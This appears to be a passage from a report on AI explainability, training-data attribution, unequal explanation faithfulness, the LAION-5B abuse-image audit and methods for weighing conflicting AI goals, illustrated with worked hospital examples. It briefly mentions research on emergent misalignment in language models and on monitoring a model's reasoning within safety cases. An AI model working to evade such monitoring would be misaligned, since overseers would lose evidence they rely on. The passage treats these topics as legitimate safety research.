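Lapuschkin and colleagues also wrote a program that groups similar heat maps, so that people don't have to inspect thousands one by one. Using it, they found that the neural network had a shortcut too. The network recognised aeroplanes partly by the plain blue strips that software had added to the edges of photographs to make them square. The team had missed this when they inspected heat maps for all 20 categories by hand.

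### Tracing an output to its training data

A heat map can show that a model relies on a tag, but not which training examples taught it to do so. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a technique from statistics that estimates how an output would change if the developer removed one training example, without retraining the model. The influence of a training example *z* on the output for a case *t* is

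influence(*z*, *t*) = ∇L(*t*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(*z*)

L is the loss, a measure of the model's error. ∇L(*z*) lists, for each weight, how much the error on *z* would rise if that weight increased slightly, and ∇L(*t*) does the same for *t*. H, the Hessian, is a table of how these rates change as the weights change, averaged over the training data. Multiplying ∇L(*z*) by the inverse of H, written H⁻¹, estimates how far *z* would move the weights. If L(*t*) measures the error relative to the answer the model actually gave, a positive score means that removing *z* should make the model less confident in that answer (*Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, 2020).

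Suppose a hospital predicts every patient's stay by averaging ten past stays. The average is five days, but one stay is wrongly recorded as 14 days. If the loss is half the squared error, H is 1 and the slope of the loss for that stay is 5 − 14 = −9. Removing that stay, one of ten, should therefore change the average by about −9/10, or −0.9 days. The true change is −1 day, because the other nine stays average four days.

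The estimate gets worse as more examples are removed. If the hospital removed five of the ten records, any change in the average would be twice the estimate. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) proposed a correction for groups of examples, which made the estimates more accurate for linear models.

For a language model with a billion weights, H would have a billion billion entries, so researchers approximate it. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) notes that such approximations have let researchers trace language models' behaviour to training data. But it cites studies in which the estimates corresponded only weakly to what happened when researchers removed or reweighted the data.

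No method has solved this problem for all purposes. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) cites DATE-LM, a 2025 benchmark on which no single method was best at all three tasks (choosing training data, filtering out toxic text and tracing facts). *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) found that redundant and distracting text makes tracing less accurate. Redundancy is a problem even in principle, because if 500 web pages state the same fact, removing one changes almost nothing. Each page may therefore get a score near zero, although together they taught the model the fact.

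The tools are nevertheless becoming easier to use. Software libraries released in 2026, such as *dattri-LLM* (2026) and Bergson, can run these methods on large language models. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that developers should judge tracing by whether it improves their pretraining decisions, and that its special value is explaining why some examples matter.

All of these methods need the training data. In April 2025, the Allen Institute for AI released OLMoTrace, which finds passages in its models' answers that also appear word for word in their training text. It searches trillions of tokens within seconds, and outsiders can check the results because the institute publishes the data. A match shows the text was in the training data, but not that the text caused the answer. If a developer publishes only the weights, outsiders can't search the data or calculate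 influence scores. If the developer deletes the data, its own staff can't either.

### Faults that explanations miss

Lapuschkin and colleagues had looked at heat maps of pictures in which they could see the tag. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested how well such explanations work when nobody knows what to look for. They deliberately trained faulty models, for example by pasting a hospital's tag onto every hand X-ray of a child who had not reached puberty. Other models learned to rely on stripes or a blurred background.

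Heat maps of the faulty model highlighted the tag fairly well when an X-ray contained it, scoring 0.65 to 0.81 for similarity to the correct map, where 1 means identical. But heat maps of sound models, which didn't use the tag, often highlighted it too, with scores of 0.46 to 0.61. None of the methods reliably revealed that a model relied on blur.

Adebayo and colleagues also compared heat maps from faulty and sound models on images without the tag, which may be the only images an engineer has. They concluded that these maps would not alert the engineer to the fault. Their figures are a little more encouraging, because three of the four methods produced only weakly similar maps for the two models. But an engineer who has only the faulty model cannot make this comparison. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) used a different measure and argued that some post-hoc explanations may reveal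 unknown shortcuts.

The team then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a model that identified dog breeds. The table gives the median answer, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
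| Heat maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning about possible shortcuts, heat maps and concept scores made people somewhat less enthusiastic about the faulty model, but the median participant didn't reject it. Only people who had both a warning and concept scores rejected it. Concept scores measure how much a prediction depends on something a person has defined, such as stripes, so they can't reveal a shortcut nobody has thought of. The training images didn't help people tell the two models apart.

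Explanations are therefore better for confirming a suspected data fault than for finding an unexpected one. Automatically grouping heat maps revealed an unexpected fault in the aeroplane pictures, but people still had to recognise that the blue strips were irrelevant.

### Explanations that are less faithful for some groups

An explanation may also describe a model more accurately for some people than for others. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) measured how often a simple explanation model gave the same answer as the model it was meant to explain, using four datasets that covered income, law students, intensive care and reoffending.

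The largest gap was in the law student data, where a neural network predicted who would pass the bar exam. LIME's agreement with the network was 21 percentage points lower for the worst-served racial group than on average. In the reoffending data, the equivalent gap was less than one point. The group with the least faithful explanations was not always the smallest.

SHAP had no gap when it used every feature, because its contributions add up to the prediction by design. Gaps appeared when the team limited explanations to fewer features, which developers often do to make them easier to read. A shorter explanation may therefore be clearer for everyone but less faithful for one group.

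Better data only partly reduced the gaps. Gaps remained when the team trained the original models on equal numbers of people from each group. With the intensive-care data, using only features that revealed little about a patient's sex reduced the gaps in agreement to at most 0.6 points, but gaps on another measure still reached 6.6 points for one type of explanation. Training LIME with more emphasis on its errors reduced the gaps on three of the four datasets.

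The team also simulated an admissions officer who relied on such explanations, and estimated that unequal faithfulness could lead to more than 200 wrong decisions among 60,000 law school applicants a year. The estimate is speculative because its assumptions about how explanations affect people came from studies of a different task.

In *Gender Bias in Explainability*, Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025) found similar problems in text. They tested six explanation methods on five older language models, partly using pairs of sentences that differed only in gendered words such as "she" and "he". Explanations from all six methods could differ significantly in quality between male and female sentences. This happened even when the models had been trained only on balanced pairs, so the team mainly blamed the explanation methods.

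*Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the explanations language models give for their decisions also vary in quality with the demographic group described, although its measure of faithfulness is only a rough external indicator. Developers who report an explanation method's average faithfulness should therefore also report it for each group, as model cards do for accuracy.

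### What the LAION-5B audit found

In 2022, LAION, a German non-profit, released LAION-5B, a dataset of about 5.85 billion links to web images and their captions. Anyone could download it, and developers used it to train image generators, including Stable Diffusion.

In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the dataset included links to child sexual abuse material. He selected images that LAION's software had marked as likely sexual and compared their digital fingerprints with those of known abuse images. He identified 3,226 suspected cases, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them. The true number was probably higher, since fingerprints mostly detect images that investigators already know.

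An ordinary quality check would almost certainly have missed these images. About one link in 1.8 million was a suspected case, so someone who inspected 100,000 random links would have had about a 5% chance of seeing one. Thiel needed the whole list, and the scores LAION published with it made the search practical.

LAION withdrew the dataset. In August 2024 it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links that matched lists from child protection organisations. Developers could compare the old and new versions to clean their own copies. This is a strong case of transparency improving data quality, because an outsider found the fault and every user could apply the correction.

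The correction was incomplete, however, because other people already had copies of the old dataset, and cleaning it didn't change models that had already learned from it. While the dataset was public, criminals could also have used it to find the images. After it was withdrawn, researchers had no official copy for studying other faults for about eight months.

Closed datasets may contain the same material, since many developers also collect images from the web. Outsiders can't check, and a developer that checks its own data privately has no obvious reason to announce what it finds. People could find the fault in LAION's dataset because the dataset was open, and LAION was criticised for it. Other developers may have concluded that secrecy is safer for their reputation.

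Using better data can also reduce transparency. A developer may buy carefully checked medical records or a publisher's archive to improve on web data. Sanderson and colleagues point out that a dataset's owner may forbid the developer from sharing it, or even disclosing its use, for commercial or privacy reasons. Outsiders would then be unable to check the data's quality for themselves.

### Open weights and buried reasons

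Researchers outside a model's developer can explain the model more easily if they have its weights. SHAP needs only a model's outputs, but influence functions and sparse autoencoders need its internal calculations. In 2024, Google DeepMind published more than 400 sparse autoencoders for its downloadable Gemma 2 models, which let researchers study those models without training their own autoencoders. Researchers outside the big developers could block the internal directions behind emergent misalignment because they had access to a model's weights.

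Explainability can help with transparency too. Sanderson and colleagues note that developers who have documented how their system works can adapt that documentation for the public. They advise fitting it to its audience.

A company can also hide a reason by disclosing too much. In 2016, Cynthia Stohl and colleagues distinguished inadvertent opacity, where important facts get lost in a large amount of published information, from strategic opacity, where someone publishes that much to hide them. If a lender gave a refused borrower all the weights of its model, the borrower would have the information behind the refusal but be no closer to knowing the reason.

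Explanations can mislead a regulator when a company offers them instead of access to its system. Suppose a lender approves 60% of men and 40% of women, and gives a regulator a simple model that supposedly explains its decisions. The simple model approves 60% of men but 55% of women. The regulator would see a gap of 5 percentage points when the real gap is 20.

Balagopalan and colleagues prove a general rule for such cases:

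gap in the explanation − gap in the original = *r*₁ − *r*₀

Each gap is group 1's approval rate minus group 0's, and each *r* is how much the explanation overstates the original's approval rate for that group on average. Here men are group 1 and women group 0, so the difference is 5 − 20 = 0 − 15. The explanation shows the correct gap only if it is wrong by the same average amount for both groups. The regulator can't check this without some of the original model's decisions, so explanations can't fully replace access.

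### A general account of the conflicts

Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many conflicts between safety goals have a common cause. Each goal requires a model's behaviour to stay the same under certain changes, a property they call invariance.

- Fairness requires the model to behave the same way when a protected characteristic, such as age, changes.
- Privacy requires it to change very little when one person's record is added to or removed from the training data.
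- Robustness requires it to keep working when conditions change, for example in a new hospital.
- Explainability requires it to respond predictably to relevant changes and ignore irrelevant ones.

By contrast, a model can raise its accuracy on ordinary test data by using any pattern that predicts the answer. The horse classifier, for example, improved its test score by using the tag, which a robust model would have ignored. Removing the tags from the training pictures would have helped both robustness and explainability.

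Privacy conflicts with tracing a model's outputs to its training records. An influence score estimates how much the model would change if one record were removed from its training data, and differential privacy limits that same change. The stronger the privacy guarantee, the less a developer can learn by tracing an output to one person's record.

Binkyte and colleagues propose using causal knowledge to decide which patterns a model should keep. They illustrate this with a simulation of 6,000 patients, in which models predict whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. In the simulation's causal diagram, age affects laboratory results and insurance type, and all three affect readmission. The hospital affects readmission through its policies, and it produces a measurement artefact that does not affect the patient. The researchers decided that a model may use laboratory results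 and hospital policy, but may not use insurance type or rely directly on age.

They compared five methods:

| Method | What it does | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Uses age, laboratory result, insurance and artefact | Fairly accurate, but worst on fairness, robustness and privacy |
| Privacy | Adds noise to all of these inputs | Less accurate, and an attacker can still infer insurance type |
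| Fairness | Drops age and penalises different average predictions for the two age groups | Fairer but less accurate, and relies more on the artefact |
| Partial causal knowledge | Drops age, varies insurance type artificially and trains on several hospitals | Most robust in a hospital held out of training |
| Full causal diagram | Uses only laboratory result and hospital | Best on accuracy, fairness, privacy and explainability |

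Among the simpler methods, the fairness penalty couldn't separate age's effect through insurance from its effect through laboratory results, so it weakened both. Adding noise didn't fully protect insurance type, because laboratory results depend on age, which also predicts insurance.

The success of the full causal method is much weaker evidence. The researchers measured fairness by how much predictions change with insurance type, and explainability by the share of variation in predictions that comes from the laboratory result and hospital. A method that uses only the laboratory result and hospital must get a perfect score on both. The privacy test also concerned insurance type, so removing that variable helped with privacy too. The method's lead in accuracy may also partly reflect extra information, because only this method received the hospital's identity directly.

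Binkyte and colleagues tested one invented set of causes and gave the best method the correct diagram, which developers rarely have in full. They acknowledge these limits and call the simulation a proof of concept.

Their alternative is to train on varied settings without a full diagram, but this fails if the same misleading pattern appears in every setting. In the pneumonia case, if every hospital gave asthmatics prompt intensive care, a model trained on many hospitals would still learn that asthma lowers the risk of death. Doctors could correct that pattern because they knew why it arose, but they considered it only after a readable model revealed it. Causal knowledge and explanations may therefore have to develop together.

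Such knowledge is harder to apply to images and language. A diagram needs named variables, such as insurance type, but an X-ray is a grid of pixels, and a language model often represents several concepts in the same internal numbers. Still, a developer doesn't always need a complete diagram. Knowing that a copyright tag has no effect on whether an image shows a car or a horse is enough to justify removing the tag.

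Even a correct diagram can't remove every conflict. In the simulation, insurance type does affect readmission, so excluding it discards a real cause. Binkyte and colleagues accept that whether this is worth doing is a moral or legal question, so the claim in their paper's full title that causality is "the solution" seems too strong.

Their account also leaves out transparency, which concerns what people know about a model more than how the model behaves. Publishing LAION-5B's list of links helped an auditor find illegal images, without altering any model's output, and could have helped a criminal find them too. A causal diagram of the data would not have changed either effect.

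## How to choose when the goals conflict

A public list of links helps both auditors and criminals, so someone has to decide whether the benefit is worth the harm. A hospital faces a similar decision when one model is more accurate and another is easier for its staff to check. Analysis can show that such a trade-off exists and how large it is, but NIST warns that analysis can't resolve it, because the answer depends on the values at stake.

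People can decide in roughly four ways: let one goal dominate, set a minimum for each goal and optimise the rest, weigh the expected harms, or argue for the whole system in a documented safety case. *Resolving Ethics Trade-offs in Implementing Responsible AI* (Sanderson, Schleiger and colleagues, 2024) surveys five approaches that partly overlap with these and concludes that none is likely to suit every organisation or system.

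In one of the five, developers list the goals and the possible models and kinds of data before they choose, then mark which choices help or harm which goals. In the survey's example, a bank wants to recognise customers by their voices. Replacing an older statistical model with a neural network raises accuracy by 5% but makes the system harder to explain. Adding images of customers' faces raises accuracy by 10% but reduces privacy. A bank that compared only the two models might think it had to give up explainability to gain accuracy, when it could give up some privacy instead.

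### A choice between two models

Suppose a hospital wants a model that sorts patients into urgent and non-urgent cases, with a nurse reviewing every result. The hospital can buy an opaque model or an explainable one. All the figures for this hospital are invented.

| | Opaque model | Explainable model |
|---|---|---|
| Cases the model gets wrong | 8% | 9% |
| Share of those errors that nurses catch | 20% | 40% |
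| Errors left after review | 8% × 0.80 = 6.4% | 9% × 0.60 = 5.4% |

The less accurate model leaves 100 fewer errors per 10,000 patients, but only because nurses catch more of its errors. If they catch a share *c*, the explainable model wins when

9% × (1 − *c*) < 6.4%, which means *c* > 1 − 6.4/9 ≈ 29%

If the explanations lull nurses into catching only 15% of the errors, 7.65% of cases remain wrong and the opaque model wins.

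Explanations helped clinicians little in experiments, so the hospital should measure the catch rate rather than assume it is 40%. NIST likewise advises that measures of accuracy should consider how people and AI perform together. Measuring a rate of 40% to within ten percentage points takes about 92 errors, or roughly 1,000 patients, which is barely enough to distinguish it from 29%.

Nurses can also overrule a model when it is right. The explainable model's advantage disappears if its explanations cause nurses to overturn an extra 1.1% of its correct results, since 1.1% of 91% is about one percentage point. The trial should therefore count all wrong final decisions, including any the nurses introduced.

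### Letting one goal dominate

If the hospital puts the model's accuracy above everything else, it will buy the opaque model and send more patients to the wrong queue. The model's accuracy is only a proxy for the accuracy of the final decision. If it puts explainability first, the hospital will buy the explainable model even if nurses catch only 15% of its errors.

The main attraction of this method is that it takes little effort. According to Sanderson and colleagues, the winning goal may be the one that is cheapest to achieve, that a regulator requires or that users prefer. They object that picking a single winner rules out balancing the goals and skips a proper assessment of risks and benefits. They associate it with "ethics washing", in which a company does the minimum needed to look responsible. In their earlier paper, they also warned that developers may choose the winning goal haphazardly.

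A single goal can reasonably decide some cases. For example, nobody should publish working links to child abuse images to make a dataset more transparent. But this rule is better understood as a limit that no benefit can override, and it doesn't help people choose between datasets that contain no such links.

### Setting a minimum for each goal

Laws often set minimum requirements. The AI Act, for example, doesn't let a provider of a high-risk system make up for unrepresentative data by writing better instructions. NIST's remark that trustworthiness is only as strong as its weakest characteristics supports this approach. A minimum can also protect people for whom a system works poorly even though its average performance is good.

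A fixed limit doesn't account for what must be given up to meet it. If a regulator banned models with error rates above 8.5%, the hospital could not buy the explainable model, even though that model leaves fewer errors after review. The regulator could instead limit the errors left after review, but these depend on the nurses as well as the model, so the developer couldn't prove compliance before selling the model. Someone also has to choose the limit, and NIST says such thresholds require human judgement.

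Several minimums together may rule out every option. If the law also required an explainable model, neither of the hospital's candidates would pass. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), written by an EU advisory panel called the High-Level Expert Group on AI, addresses a related problem. It says that a system should not go ahead in its current form if nobody can identify an ethically acceptable trade-off. PANELFIT's *Ethical principles* reproduces this passage with small changes.

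This rule is sensible when doing without the system is safe. But if nurses working alone would get 12% of cases wrong, rejecting both models would leave about twice as many errors as using either. Whoever sets a minimum should therefore compare the rejected systems with what would replace them.

### Weighing expected harms

To weigh expected harms, the hospital multiplies the probability of each kind of error by how bad it is and adds the results. Suppose the errors left after review, per 10,000 patients, are as follows:

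| | Opaque model | Explainable model |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent patients told to wait | 100 | 150 |
| Other patients treated as urgent | 540 | 390 |
| Total | 640 | 540 |

The explainable model makes 150 fewer unnecessary referrals but misses 50 more urgent patients. The opaque model therefore does less harm if missing an urgent patient is more than three times as bad as an unnecessary referral, which it almost certainly is.

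Sanderson and colleagues describe a version of this approach that starts with a table of possible failures, showing how likely and how damaging each one is. Developers then ask which failures they could make less likely by compromising on another goal, and add safeguards to limit the damage to that goal. For example, a bank might reduce break-ins to accounts by collecting images of customers' faces, then protect the images with extra security. But developers may miss failures or misjudge their likelihood, and the safeguards may not make up for the lost privacy.

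Another version gives each option a score from 0 to 1 on each goal, multiplies the scores by weights that add up to 1, and picks the highest total. Sanderson and colleagues note that the scores and weights can be subjective. The choice of scale can matter more than the weights. Suppose the hospital scores the opaque model 0.92 for accuracy and 0.2 for explainability, and the explainable one 0.91 and 0.8. The explainable model wins unless accuracy gets more than 98% of the weight. But if the hospital rescales each goal so that the better model gets 1 and the worse one 0, the opaque model wins if accuracy gets more than half the weight.

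Expected harm avoids this problem by using a common unit, but it can only include harms that someone has thought of. It will therefore tend to undervalue transparency and explainability, which are useful partly because they reveal harms that nobody anticipated, such as the danger to asthmatics in the pneumonia case. The hospital could add an allowance for unknown faults, but it would have little basis for choosing its size.

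### When the errors fall on one group

Suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 patients belong to a minority, and that the opaque model's remaining errors are spread evenly across all patients while the explainable model's are concentrated in the minority.

| Errors left after review | Opaque model | Explainable model |
|---|---|---|
| Majority (9,000 patients) | 576 (6.4%) | 240 (2.7%) |
| Minority (1,000 patients) | 64 (6.4%) | 300 (30%) |
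| Total | 640 (6.4%) | 540 (5.4%) |

Someone who wants the fewest errors overall would still choose the explainable model. A hospital that set a maximum error rate of 10% for every group would have to reject it, and so would someone who gives priority to the worst-off group. The explainable model makes 336 fewer errors in the majority and 236 more in the minority. Someone weighing harms would therefore also choose the opaque model if they counted an error in the minority as more than 1.42 times as bad as one in the majority. Extra weight might be justified if, for example, minority patients find it harder to get a second opinion.

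Finding out why the explainable model fails the minority seems a better first step than splitting patients between the two models, especially since people can read the explainable one. Using the explainable model for the majority and the opaque one for the minority would leave only 304 errors, but the hospital would need to know each patient's group, and sorting patients this way could break discrimination law. It would also deny explanations to the patients most likely to need them.

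The overall figure of 5.4% doesn't show any of this. NIST says only that accuracy measurements "may include" separate results for different segments of the data. For a choice like this, the hospital needs those results from before and after review, because nurses may also be worse at catching errors in one group.

### When the test data are faulty

Suppose that 3% of the patients in the test have the wrong label. The true error rates then depend on which model has learned to repeat those wrong labels. In the table, one model repeats two-thirds of them and the other repeats none.

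| | Opaque model | Explainable model |
|---|---|---|
| Measured error | 8% | 9% |
| True error if the opaque model repeats wrong labels | 9% | 6% |
| Left after review | 7.2% | 3.6% |
| True error if the explainable model repeats wrong labels | 5% | 10% |
| Left after review | 4.0% | 6.0% |

For example, if the opaque model repeats wrong labels, its measured error of 8% consists of 7% real errors and 1% correct answers marked wrong. Adding the 2% of wrong answers that the test marked right gives a real error rate of 9%. The table assumes that nurses still catch 20% and 40% of the real errors, but the hospital would also have to remeasure those rates if it had calculated them from the faulty labels.

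The same test scores can therefore favour either model, and giving accuracy more or less weight won't correct them. To learn which model is more accurate, the hospital can ask doctors to recheck only the patients on whom the models disagree. This is enough because there are only two possible answers, so when the models agree, they are either both right or both wrong. To learn how many errors each model makes, the doctors would also have to check a sample of the patients on whom the models agree.

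### Arguing the whole case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Operators in industries such as nuclear power and offshore oil have long written them. The hospital's main claim might be that patients will be safer with the explainable model than with the alternatives. Narrower claims about the test labels, the nurses' catch rate and the errors in each group would support it, each with its own evidence. A critic can then challenge a particular step without disputing the whole decision.

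In 2024, Joshua Clymer and colleagues proposed safety cases for advanced AI, in which a developer might argue, for instance, that a model can't cause a catastrophe or that safeguards would stop it. The model's readable reasoning could support the claim about safeguards. If that reasoning became harder to monitor, the developer would have to find other evidence or withdraw the claim.

Principlism, the last of Sanderson and colleagues' five approaches, could supply part of the argument in a safety case, though they don't discuss safety cases. It comes from medical ethics and sets six conditions for overriding one principle in favour of another. The table applies these conditions to giving up a percentage point of accuracy for explainability.

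| Condition | What the hospital would have to show |
|---|---|
| The preferred goal has the stronger justification | Explanations lead to less harm after review |
| The sacrifice has a realistic chance of achieving its purpose | Nurses catch more than 29% of errors in a trial |
| No morally better alternative exists | It has considered other models and other ways of reviewing results |
| The sacrifice is as small as possible | No equally readable model is more accurate |
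| The hospital minimises the bad effects | Nurses get extra help with cases the model handles badly |
| The hospital treats those affected impartially | It has not ignored the interests of any group |

The condition about alternatives is harder to meet than it looks. If a second nurse caught 20% of the errors the first one missed, the opaque model would leave 5.12% of cases wrong, slightly fewer than the explainable model would with one nurse. The explainable model might do better still with two nurses, but the hospital would have to compare the cost of each arrangement.

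Two careful teams can apply all six conditions and still reach different decisions if one wants to minimize total harm and the other wants to protect the worst-off. Sanderson and colleagues add that AI development lacks medicine's shared goals, long professional history and accountability, so principles may influence AI developers less than they influence doctors.

A more dangerous weakness is that the people who write safety cases usually set out to show that the system is safe. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger. The people preparing it had widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway, so they treated the work as paperwork. An independent reviewer whose job is to find flaws can reduce this risk, but only with enough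 time and access, and the power to delay the system's use.

The Expert Group asked for much of what such a reviewer would need. According to the text in PANELFIT, decision-makers should identify the interests and values involved, acknowledge the trade-off openly, and assess its risk to ethical principles and fundamental rights. They should also explain and document their choice, take responsibility for how they made it, and keep reviewing it. The group turned its guidelines into a checklist in July 2020, but the European Commission describes the checklist as a self-assessment, so a developer can complete it without anyone else checking the answers.

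NIST likewise wants organisations to resolve trade-offs in a transparent and justifiable way. The playbook for its framework adds that a choice between performance and transparency may need regular reassessment. The hospital should record the break-even catch rate of 29% as well as its decision to buy the explainable model. If nurses caught 40% of errors in the trial but only 25% a year later, 6.75% of cases would remain wrong. Staff who knew the break-even rate would see that the reason for choosing the explainable model no longer held.
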